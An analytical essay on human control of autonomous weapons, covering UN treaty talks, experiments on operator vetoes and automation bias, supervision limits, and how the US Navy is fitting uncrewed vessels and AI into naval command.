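No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be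 legally binding.

According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop". In October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

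The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. A Phalanx firing at missiles over open water would probably be restricted rather than banned. The more immediate dispute would be over what supervision the restrictions should require, because governments have not agreed on a standard. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts the American phrase "appropriate levels" of judgement with Britain's "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Neither phrase makes clear whether a human veto is enough.

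### Is a veto enough human control?

Supporters of supervised weapons can point out that waiting for approval to fire at a fast missile may lose the ship, and that people make many of the mistakes human control is supposed to prevent. CNAS cites an analysis of Afghanistan in which misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused, and humans made most of those errors. CNAS also suggests that better automatic processing might have prevented the *Vincennes* disaster. That is possible, but the ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, and the crew still believed it was descending.

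A more persuasive argument is that humans control weapons mainly through the limits they set before activating them. CNAS describes CAPTOR, an American mine introduced in 1979, which sat on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Nobody could veto an attack, but the mine did not attack surface ships, there were no civilian submarines to hit, and allied crews knew which areas to avoid, so CNAS considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low. If that is right, a weapon can be under adequate human control without a veto.

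By the same argument, a veto may contribute little when the operator has only a few seconds or sees only the computer's conclusion. An operator's silence, like an admiral's, is ambiguous. Officials may treat a stop switch as proof of control and spend less effort on the limits that actually prevent mistakes.

Those limits are harder to write when a weapon searches a wider area for longer. The US military tested a small flying weapon, LOCAAS, that could travel up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. CNAS reports that the Pentagon never introduced it because officials feared it would attack the wrong things, especially when searching larger areas for longer. A data link could have let an operator supervise it, but would have added cost and given an enemy another target.

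A veto therefore seems sufficient for a ship's close defence when the crew has restricted the targets, area and time in advance, and can turn the automatic mode off when friendly or civilian aircraft are near. It is a much weaker safeguard for a weapon that searches for targets on land, where civilians and combatants may look alike and the right decision can depend on who else is nearby. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that whether a system's use is permissible usually depends more on the context and limits of use than on the system itself. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees human monitoring of actions that AI starts, but the long record of Aegis and Phalanx offers little evidence that monitoring would be enough for such actions.

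## Can a person veto a fast machine in time?

Unlike a combat investigation, a laboratory experiment can show how often a veto works, because the experimenter plants the mistakes and counts how many the operator stops. The main experiments on approving and vetoing date from about 1999 to 2008. The automation they tested is outdated, because it followed fixed rules and had not learned from data, but human operators have presumably changed much less.

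### Ten levels of automation

The experimenters took their vocabulary from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Such a vehicle may have to react before its operator has received the picture, so a computer has to do part of the work. Sheridan and Verplank ranked the possible divisions of work between operator and computer in ten levels.

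| Level | What the computer does | Closest form of command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Direct order |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one | Direct order, with advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Command by consent |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the operator vetoes it within a set time | Command by negation |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the operator always, on request, or when its program calls for it | Full delegation |
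| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the operator | Full delegation, with no report |

Researchers usually call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". One advantage of a level 6 machine over a human subordinate is that it can give the same notice every time and display a countdown.

One machine can operate at several levels of automation at once. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, separate flying an uncrewed aircraft from navigating it and from using its sensors and weapons. A person can supervise several aircraft only if the aircraft fly themselves, so the choice between consent and veto mostly concerns navigation and weapons.

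### Experiments with approval and veto

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, consent and exception by having twelve people search for targets with one, two or four simulated aircraft. Some participants had a computer aid that was always right, and others had one that was wrong 5 percent of the time. Participants performed best and were most aware of the situation under consent. But as Cummings and Mitchell note, a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference, so the evidence for consent is weaker than the first result suggests.

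Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a robotics professor, worked with Mitchell to test a timed veto. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Each person did a quiet half-hour session and a busy one, with the simulation running at about four times real speed. Three people used each of four displays. On the most automatic display, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so the operator could stop it. Now and then a text message removed a target from the list, and the operator had to make sure no aircraft attacked it.

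Across all the displays, participants wrongly destroyed seven targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions. Each person nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the busy sessions and two in the quiet ones, for totals of 36 and 24. The error rates were therefore roughly 19 and 4 percent, though the actual number of chances depended on where people had sent their aircraft.

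Workload had a statistically significant effect, but the type of display did not. People with the veto display destroyed more wrong targets than people with the two intermediate displays, and Cummings and Mitchell suspect that the veto group had become content to let the computer fire. But people who armed and fired everything by hand also made more of these mistakes, and complacency about automatic firing can't explain that. Each display was tested by three people, so one careless participant could have produced either result.

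The people with a veto also did best on questions about what was happening at that moment, probably because they had less to do, but they still let mistakes through. The cancellation arrived in a chat window and the veto box appeared beside the aircraft's timeline, so an operator had to connect the two.

Requiring approval doesn't solve this problem. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict, which a pilot could avoid by refusing the instruction or intervening. Their earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, for example an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation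 conflict, the automation carries out an instruction in a way the pilot does not expect.

The pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially when they were short of time. They did worst on implementation conflicts, which they missed most often when the automation did more than they expected. The Patriot crew that made its launchers ready in 2003 was also caught out by automation that did more than expected. Operators can give informed approval only if they can foresee what the machine will do next, and these pilots had poor feedback to help them.

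Olson and Sarter's results suggest that prior approval may catch far fewer than the 80 percent of mistakes assumed in the earlier model of consent and negation, which would weaken the case for waiting for approval. They did not test a veto, so their results can't show whether it works better than consent.

### Automation bias and loss of attention

People who supervise machines can fail by reviewing a wrong decision and accepting it, or by not reviewing it at all. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without seeking evidence against it. If a machine needs consent to act, a biased operator has to approve a mistake for it to go through, but if the operator only has a veto, the mistake goes through when the operator does nothing, whether from bias or inattention.

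Cummings measured the first kind of failure in work on a version of the Tomahawk missile that the Navy could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students a paper chart of missiles in the air and asked which one should attack a newly discovered target. In one of two trials, symbols on the chart showed how a computer ranked the candidate missiles. The students decided faster with the ranking but were not significantly more accurate overall.

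Half the students received a wrong recommendation because the computer could not take some intelligence into account, and they made significantly more errors than those who received a correct one. Cummings and Guerlain say this suggests a bias but does not prove its cause, since a problem with conflicting information may simply be harder. As a precaution, they changed the design so that the next prototype would list the missiles able to reach the target but recommend none. They also cite a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice in flight. Pilots with a computer's advice did better than unaided pilots when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong.

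Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If operators follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them worse supervisors than no course. But the participants were members of the public who were not defending a ship or working against a countdown, so the pattern may be different for a trained watch team.

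*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends that designers follow one consistent philosophy and explain any departure from it to people who know the older version. The policies and procedures of the organisations that use a system can also encourage too much trust, and the paper compares Patriot with Aegis on this point.

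Distrust may not help either. Olson's *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), the dissertation behind the pilot studies, finds that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation contributed to missed conflicts. Pilots who distrusted the automation evidently still didn't know what to check.

Operators can also lose attention because they have too little to do. The National Academies' *Supervisory Control Systems* describes jobs that give an operator "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", with important interventions needed rarely and at unpredictable times. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer moving round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half-hour. Holding a veto over a reliable weapon is a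 similar task, except that the need to use it may not arise for years. The *Stark*'s watch team had more to do than Mackworth's subjects, but had grown used to aircraft that passed without attacking.

Current AI could reduce some of these problems and worsen others. Wood and colleagues, writing in February 2026, describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars and other sources. Palantir says it alerts users when conditions they have set occur, and answers questions in ordinary language. That could help an operator understand a contact sooner. But an operator with 30 seconds cannot check a fluent explanation against the raw data, and may find it more persuasive than the coloured box in the Cummings experiment. Wood and colleagues list automation bias and a bias towards action among the worries about such aids, but measure neither. They also cite a 2026 study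 by Lushenko of AI's effect on strategic decisions in the US military. Strategic decisions usually allow far more than 30 seconds, so even a clear result there would not settle how well a watch team can use a veto.

### What has to fit into thirty seconds

To use a veto, an operator has to notice the announcement, understand the situation, decide, and send the veto to the machine. The time for a veto is the sum of these steps:

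T = noticing + understanding + deciding + transmitting

The times below are invented, but they show how easily the total can exceed the 30 seconds that Cummings and Mitchell allowed.

| Step | Operator already watching this machine | Operator busy with another machine |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Understanding | 12 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Deciding | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
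| Transmitting | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Total | 24 seconds | 37 seconds |

The watching operator has six seconds to spare, while the busy one is seven seconds late. With six seconds of warning, neither could complete all four steps in time to stop a Phalanx. An operator who had followed the missile from the horizon with a hand on the switch might stop the Phalanx in time, having already done most of the noticing and understanding.

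A watching operator who takes 24 seconds on average can still veto too late. Suppose the four steps vary independently, with standard deviations of 4, 6, 3 and 1 seconds. The total then has a standard deviation of √(16 + 36 + 9 + 1), or 7.9 seconds. If it is normally distributed, 22 percent of vetoes arrive too late. A tired operator will probably be slow at every step, which would make late vetoes more common.

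A slow communications link delays both the announcement to the operator and the veto to the machine. If the link adds three seconds each way, the watching operator's average rises to 30 seconds and half the vetoes fail. Cummings similarly warned in Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) that communication delays or a stressed remote operator could cost lives. A self-driving car can often stop and wait for its supervisor, but a weapon under command by negation keeps going unless it receives a veto.

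Even a veto in time requires the operator to recognise the mistake. The share of mistakes that a veto stops, v in the earlier model, is therefore:

v = chance of answering in time × chance of recognising the mistake

If the operator answers in time in 78 percent of cases and would recognise 80 percent of mistakes, the veto stops 62 percent of mistakes. With a 60-second window, nearly every answer would be in time, but the share of mistakes stopped would rise only to about 80 percent unless the operator also used the extra time to find better information.

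### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate the number of machines one person can handle, called fan-out, from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. The simplest formula is:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose each armed drone announces a shot once every ten minutes, and the operator needs 24 seconds to check it. Each drone then runs for 576 seconds between checks, so the fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can supervise, is 576 / 24 + 1 = 25.

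That figure assumes that no drone ever has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A machine may wait while the operator works out what it needs, while the operator deals with other machines, or because the operator hasn't noticed it needs attention. If each drone waits an average of 24 seconds, fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, falls from 25 to 13. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, including these waits cut predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mostly because operators failed to notice that a machine needed attention. Operators did better under management by exception because the computer handled routine actions, but unnoticed problems still cut their capacity by 17 percent.

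Operators' performance also declines well before they are busy all the time. When 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, their performance and awareness fell significantly at 16. The results suggested that operators should be busy no more than about 70 percent of the time. Under that limit, one person should supervise at most 17 drones, rather than the 25 that the simple formula allows.

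Even 17 machines are far too many for one person to supervise by veto. A neglected drone will fire if no one objects in time, whereas fan-out treats a neglected machine as one that does less useful work, like the aircraft in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment that circled a target for nearly five minutes before its operator noticed. Suppose one person supervises ten drones that together announce an average of one shot per minute, each with a 30-second window for a veto. If each check takes 24 seconds, the operator is busy only 40 percent of the time. But if a second announcement comes less than 18 seconds after the first, the operator can't finish checking both before the second drone fires. If the announcements come at random, 26 percent of them will be followed by another within 18 seconds. Drones attacking together would announce their shots even closer together.

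Overloaded operators sometimes cope by neglecting part of the job. In the Cummings and Mitchell experiment, one participant concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets, while another tried to manage all four at once and missed six. Ignoring some aircraft was the better choice there because it mostly meant missing a target, but under a veto system, ignoring a drone would give it permission to fire.

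### Longer windows, alerts and limits set in advance

A longer veto window helps if lack of time is the problem. Olson and Sarter's pilots missed more conflicts under time pressure, which supports giving operators more time. But the pilots often missed conflicts for other reasons, such as not knowing what the automation was about to do.

Longer veto windows also overlap more. The average number open at once is the rate of announcements multiplied by the length of the window. At one announcement a minute, an average of 0.5 windows are open at once if each lasts 30 seconds, and five if each lasts five minutes. With longer windows, the operator has more time for each decision but more decisions to keep track of. A drone that takes ten minutes to reach its target can announce the attack five minutes ahead without delaying it. A gun defending against a missile would have to hold its fire during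 a longer window, causing the same delay as requiring consent.

Operators with plenty of time still have to choose when to intervene. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods asked working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers to handle problems in a proposed system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would manage only exceptions. Controllers who stepped in early had little evidence to justify it and took away the freedom the system was meant to provide, but if they waited for clear evidence, they had little time left to fix the problem. The discussions took place without the load of real traffic, but the dilemma applies to any veto. An admiral can recall a drone ten minutes from its target on a weak suspicion, or wait for better information and risk being too late.

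Alerting the operator only to unusual cases reduces the number of decisions. Suppose one in every 1,000 proposed shots is wrong, and the system flags 90 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. The operator then checks about 51 shots instead of 1,000. But fewer than 2 percent of the alerts concern real mistakes, so the operator will soon learn to expect false alarms. The other 10 percent of mistakes produce no alert. Those may be the worst ones, because a computer that has classified an airliner as a missile with high confidence is unlikely to flag it.

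Cummings and Mitchell's experiment also shows that a warning can use up the attention it is supposed to save. One display highlighted periods when the operator was likely to be overloaded and suggested schedule changes. It produced the worst scores in the busy sessions, because operators treated distant, uncertain warnings as seriously as immediate ones and spent their time asking to postpone attacks. The display flagged workload rather than wrong targets, so a better-designed alert for mistakes might do well.

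Limits set in advance do not depend on the operator's attention when the weapon fires. In the same experiment, the computer could fire when an aircraft was armed, at its assigned target and within the permitted time. Removing a target from the attack list did not remove the computer's permission to fire at it, so the operator had to notice the cancellation message and veto the attack. If removing the target had also locked the weapons against it, the operator would not have needed the veto. The same lock could have prevented all eight wrong attacks, including those in which a person fired by hand.

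Nobody tested such a lock in that experiment, so this is an inference from how the mistakes happened. The lock would also have worked only for cancellations that someone entered correctly and reached the aircraft. A limit can forbid firing at a listed target, outside an area or after a certain time, but it can't cover dangers that nobody foresaw. For those, the operator still needs a veto and few enough machines to have a chance of using it.

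## How are uncrewed vessels and AI being fitted into naval command?

In autumn 2026 the US Navy deployed a large uncrewed vessel with a carrier strike group for the first time. The Navy had not yet decided which officers should command such vessels across the fleet.

### A commander for uncrewed systems

On 9 February 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, issued a directive called the Fighting Instructions. In it he tells the Navy to send smaller forces, some with uncrewed craft, to places where it might once have sent a carrier. Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* reports that the directive also orders a plan for how fleet commanders will use robotic and autonomous systems, because no model for this exists yet.

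Caudle told reporters the next day that one kind of uncrewed craft can rarely complete a mission by itself, according to Military Times. Yet the Navy keeps underwater drones with its submarine force, uncrewed surface vessels with its surface force and uncrewed aircraft with its aviators. He wanted to combine them in packages that a regional commander could request. He also wanted task force commanders responsible only for uncrewed systems, who would use the packages to achieve what a strike group commander needed. The Navy had been discussing the idea for only two weeks.

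Such an officer's power would depend on the post. A functional group commander under the CWC could start actions, subject to the admiral's veto, while a coordinator could only supply craft to the warfare commanders. If the officer led a separate task force, the admiral might have to request the package instead of commanding it, and the quarrel over destroyers off Beirut in 1983 suggests how that could go wrong. A package that hunts submarines would also do the sea combat commander's job, so someone would have to decide which of the two officers held TACON of each craft.

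Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, had a similar worry. He told Breaking Defense that a separate commander could advocate for these systems, but that the Navy might do better to leave them with its existing communities, where more officers would learn to use them and there would be less to coordinate.

So far the Navy has created a centre to write the doctrine, announced on 24 September (Seapower, *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center*, 2026). Led by Rear Admiral Melvin Smith, the centre will test uncrewed systems in realistic conditions, develop tactics for them and train sailors. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center*, it does not take command of the uncrewed units already in the fleet, and a separate office buys the equipment.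 Smith's staff may therefore write the rules on who can veto an uncrewed vessel, but other officers will have to apply them. Defense Daily's *CNO Downplays Near Term Unmanned Hybrid Fleet* reports that in October Caudle still thought the concepts for deploying uncrewed forces too fragile to make the fleet a full hybrid of crewed and uncrewed ships.

The forces fighting Iran have set up dedicated drone units. *CENTCOM launches multinational attack drone task force* (Stassis, 2026) describes Task Force Scorpion Strike, which US special operations forces in the Middle East set up in December 2025. That month it launched an attack drone from a Navy warship. In July 2026 it took part in strikes on Iranian ports that also involved uncrewed attack vessels. A multinational version, Task Force Falcon Strike, is to follow.

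The Pentagon wants to go further and create a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the new command would support the regional commands and that the Pentagon needs Congress to legislate for it. None of these plans makes clear whether a strike group's admiral could veto an attack by another commander's drone if it was launched from one of the group's destroyers.

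### The *Seahawk* deployment

The carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* left San Diego on 8 October, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, puts the departure in late September. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the uncrewed vessel deployed with the carrier's strike group was the *Seahawk*, which is 42 metres long and can operate for months. Its maker, Leidos (2026), had announced on 8 September that the *Seahawk* was operating with the group.

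A squadron for uncrewed vessels and a Navy laboratory ran the *Seahawk* as a prototype until the Navy transferred it to the operational fleet on 14 April 2026, according to OKDiario's *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026). Leidos states that the vessel now works within the strike group's command-and-control framework, which suggests the admiral can assign it to a warfare commander like any other escort. The sea combat commander would be the obvious choice, since the *Seahawk* was delivered mainly to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. But the Navy does not appear to have said publicly who holds tactical control (TACON) of the vessel or where its operators sit. In 2021, a strike group's commander also led a U.S. Navy exercise that combined crewed and uncrewed forces.

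Bloomberg also reports that the *Roosevelt*'s personnel operated the *Seahawk* during the summer's RIMPAC exercise near Hawaii. That would be useful evidence about who controls the vessel, but the report is probably mistaken, because Leidos says the only vessel of this class at RIMPAC was the *Seahawk*'s older sister, *Sea Hunter*.

Leidos says the *Seahawk* can, on its own, find its way, obey the international rules for preventing collisions, avoid areas its operators have forbidden, switch to another communications path when one fails, and follow a set route without GPS. These abilities all concern movement. A person sets the route and the forbidden areas beforehand, and the vessel chooses its own turns within those limits. An operator with a working link can presumably overrule it, which would make this command by negation for navigation.

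Leidos also reports that its vessels and software have covered more than 200,000 nautical miles in 14,000 hours of autonomous operation. This is good evidence that the vessels can stay at sea, but it would be better evidence about delegation if Leidos reported how often a person had to step in.

Nothing published suggests that the *Seahawk* is allowed to attack on its own. Leidos delivered it unarmed in 2021, and the Navy has not released details of its present equipment. Martin thought in June that the Navy was probably not ready to have it fire weapons on this deployment. Hung Cao, the acting Navy Secretary, hinted at an armed role in October when he called the vessel a force multiplier and added, "Imagine having more guns out there." Another Leidos-built vessel, the *Ranger*, test-fired a large missile in 2021. The test showed that an uncrewed ship can carry such a weapon, but it provided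 little evidence about who should decide to use it.

The *Roosevelt* is also the first carrier with a control centre for uncrewed aircraft, according to Defense News' *USS Theodore Roosevelt becomes first carrier with built-in unmanned air warfare center* (2026). The centre will support the MQ-25A, which refuels fighters in flight. This tanker needs no authority to fire, but its controllers still have to decide what it should do if they lose contact.

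### When the link or the controlling ship is lost

In October 2026 the defence publisher Shephard published *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, which quotes Caudle's warning that methods proven on land in Ukraine would be much harder to use across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific.

Suppose an admiral lets an armed uncrewed vessel attack enemy warships in a certain area, provided it announces each attack first so the admiral can veto it. If the communications link fails, the admiral can no longer veto an attack, but the vessel still has the delegated authority and will attack, because under its orders silence counts as permission.

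Radio silence does the same to a human captain, as in the earlier cruiser example, but the captain at least knows why the radio is quiet. An uncrewed vessel may not know whether the enemy is jamming it, its own antenna has failed, the admiral has ordered radio silence, or the controlling ship has sunk.

As a precaution, the controlling ship can transmit a regular signal, and the vessel can treat silence as permission only while it receives that signal. This makes the vessel less likely to attack when a veto could not reach it, but it lets an enemy prevent the vessel from attacking by jamming the signal, and the transmissions may reveal the controlling ship's position. The signal also does not show whether the officer with the veto is paying attention.

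Whoever sends the vessel out therefore has to choose beforehand what it will do when contact ends.

| Default | What the vessel does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Carries out its last orders | Acts on old information, and nobody can cancel an attack |
| Hold | Waits in a set area with its weapons locked | Leaves a gap in the force, which an enemy can create by jamming |
| Return | Goes to a set meeting point | Abandons the task, and may lead an enemy to the force |
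| Pass to another commander | Takes orders from a named alternate | Needs a second ship with the right equipment, codes and information |

Continuing gets riskier with time. Ten minutes after the last report, a target ship that can make 15 knots could be anywhere within 2.5 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 20 square nautical miles. After fifty minutes, the radius is 12.5 nautical miles and the area about 490 square nautical miles. The vessel's own sensors may find a ship in that area, but the vessel must then determine without outside help whether that ship is the target.

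The earlier model of mistakes and delay can show when the authority should lapse. Let q again be the chance that an attack is wrong and L the cost of a wrong attack, and let M be the cost of failing to make a right one. With no veto, continuing is better than holding when:

qL < (1 − q)M

which is the same as q < M / (L + M). If a wrong attack costs nine times as much as a missed one, the vessel should continue only while q is below 10 percent. Suppose q is 2 percent when the link fails and rises by one percentage point every five minutes. The authority to attack should then expire after forty minutes. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody would know q this well, but a commander can still set an expiry time in the orders. Directive 3000.09 lets a weapon that reaches such a limit stop or ask for instructions, but over a broken link it can only stop.

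Holding position is safer for bystanders but makes jamming more rewarding. A motionless vessel with no crew is also easier to capture than a moving one.

Returning works best when the destination is fixed. Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer at the Hudson Institute, told Breaking Defense that the *Seahawk* is slower than the carrier and could be left behind. A vessel making 15 knots needs ten hours to reach a meeting point 150 nautical miles away, and in that time a carrier making 25 knots can travel 250. Returning to the carrier protects an uncrewed tanker aircraft but may strand the fighters that were relying on its fuel.

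If the controlling ship has sunk, holding and returning may both leave the vessel waiting for orders that the ship can no longer send. Passing control to an alternate is then the best choice, and CWC doctrine already provides alternates for human commanders. Passing control is riskier when the first ship has only been jammed. If a second destroyer takes over and the jamming then stops, both crews will believe they control the vessel and may order it in different directions. Under NATO's rule, an officer who replaces a lost OTC keeps command until ordered otherwise. Applying that rule here would help, because the first ship would have to ask for control back.

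A vessel can have different defaults for different functions when it loses contact with its commander. A scout could keep navigating and listening, lock any weapons immediately, accept orders from a named alternate, and head for a meeting point if it heard from nobody within two hours. For an armed vessel in a war zone that merchant ships have left, an admiral might reasonably let the authority to attack last longer.

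### Changing the CWC for a dispersed fleet

An alternate commander can take over only if enough ships have trained commanders aboard. This is one reason to look at proposals for spreading command more widely, although the main argument for them concerns China's fleet.

Captain Bill Shafley, in *A New DESRON Staff*, objects to how the Navy uses its destroyer squadron staffs. During the Cold War, these staffs sailed in destroyers and ran several groups of ships that hunted submarines and missile-armed warships before the enemy could fire. They later moved to the carriers, because the carriers were mostly bombing targets ashore from fairly safe waters and needed only one or two ships to defend them. Shafley expects that a strike group facing a strong Chinese fleet would have to defend its carrier in one place while some of its ships attack in another, and he doubts that it has enough command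 staff to do both. Powers made much the same complaint in the 1980s.

Shafley would keep the staff at about its present 40 to 45 people but give it more planners, an information warfare cell, a helicopter pilot and an officer from patrol aircraft. The staff would have six watch sections so it could split up and command from two places. It could serve in the carrier one week, in a smaller ship the next, and ashore after that. Before deploying, it would have to show that it could do this in the strike group's six-week final exercise.

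Shafley would not abolish the CWC. The staff would still normally serve as a warfare commander protecting a major ship, with up to five ships assigned. The plan's weak point is probably endurance. Six sections sharing the watch equally would each work four hours a day. If the staff split evenly between two places, each place would have three sections, each working eight hours a day. Shafley calls the plan "aspirational" and developed it without considering resources. He doesn't discuss uncrewed vessels, but a second command team at sea could also take control of them if their controlling ship were lost.

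In 2016 Coleman Ward, a submarine officer then studying at the Naval War College, proposed "Autonomous Warfare", which combines looser command of human crews with more use of uncrewed craft. He tested it on an imagined fight over an island, in which three groups of three warships operate at a distance from the carrier.

In the first version, the enemy comes round both ends of the island. The groups know what the CWC wants, so they defend themselves and win without detailed instructions. In the second, the enemy jams the radios, concentrates on the northern group and knocks out its best submarine hunter. The survivors can't reach the CWC or the warfare commanders in the carrier. Ward would therefore give each group its own commander and alternate, with authority over every kind of fighting and the right to join a neighbouring group without asking permission.

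The second version damages the CWC less than it appears to. As in the earlier example when the flagship was hit, the ships can fight on, but nobody can decide whether the neighbouring group should leave its own area to help. Ward's local commanders could decide that between them. But he recognises that they might leave the carrier more exposed and less well informed, and he recommends wargames and exercises to test this. His imagined battle can't settle the question because he chose how it would go.

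Ward gives uncrewed craft a modest role. Underwater drones would watch for the enemy west of the island, aircraft would scout and relay messages between ships that can't see each other, and surface vessels, such as the prototype that became *Sea Hunter*, would follow submarines. People in the ships would still fire the weapons. This avoids the most serious danger of a lost link, because a scout that loses contact leaves its commander poorly informed but doesn't attack anyone. The relay aircraft could keep some links working, though they too would have to withstand jamming.

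Caudle now wants subordinates to practise mission command routinely. Janes, a defence publisher, quotes him as saying that it "cannot be something we fall back on when networks fail". Human crews would then have less to change when the link breaks. An uncrewed vessel would need its commander's purpose in a form that software can follow.

### Building intent into the software

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026), two researchers at the National Defense University in Washington, argue that a human who approves or vetoes each strike intervenes too late. By then an AI system may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the human chooses only among the options that remain. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They propose that the commander set intent and limits beforehand, as constraints and weightings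 that shape everything the system does.

In the version that Breaking Defense published, they describe the system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where f is how quickly something changes. Slow parts include the commander's intent and policy limits. Fast parts include reactions to a sudden threat. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part to produce the behaviour that results, S(f). The simplest way to write this is:

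S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

W weights slow and fast changes separately. If W is 1 for slow changes and 0.2 for fast ones, the system keeps fully to its long-term aim and responds to sudden events at a fifth of its usual strength.

Speed doesn't distinguish right actions from wrong ones. Firing at a missile and firing at an airliner that looks like a missile are equally fast reactions, so turning down fast reactions weakens the ship's defence as well as preventing the mistake. A ban on firing into an air corridor would need a separate rule, because it depends on where the target is. The article also defines S(f) inconsistently, as the resulting behaviour in the text and as "supervisory constraints" in a caption. Annett and Giordano report no tests. For now the proposal is an analogy, although its basic idea of setting limits early is sound and predates AI.

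*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), which the National Defense University had published a month earlier, uses the same name for a model with adjustable autonomy, so neither article is independent support for the other. Both carry disclaimers that the views are only their writers'. At the first two of the model's five levels, AI gathers information or recommends actions, and a human decides. At the third, AI carries out limited tasks while a human supervises and can intervene. At the fourth and fifth, AI chooses and acts, and humans exercise their authority beforehand through design, testing and limits on use.

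Across the levels, the human role therefore shifts from making decisions to holding something like a veto, and then to setting bounds. Annett and Giordano think passive monitoring is not enough at the third level, and want set points at which a human must review what is happening. The model also requires a human checkpoint when a situation escalates past a stated threshold, which is command by consent. This is hard to reconcile with the later article's objection to stopping the machine for approval.

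A commander would raise or lower the level to suit the mission, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. The hard cases at sea combine high risk with no time to spare, as when a fast contact approaches the carrier near a busy air route, and the model includes no rule for which should take priority. This article also reports no tests of the model.

### Uncrewed aircraft with crewed ones

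The US Air Force faces a more concrete version of the problem with its plan for more than 1,000 "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers whether a fighter pilot or a headquarters should direct them and concludes that it depends on the mission.

When the situation changes quickly, CSIS would put the pilot in charge of the uncrewed aircraft. In its example, two F-35s, each with four uncrewed aircraft, meet more enemies than expected. The flight leader sends the uncrewed aircraft to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed fighters pull back. For a planned attack on supply lines, a command centre would direct the uncrewed aircraft, because it can see the whole campaign and time the attack with missiles from ships and the ground. When the aircraft support troops,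 the controller on the ground could take over.

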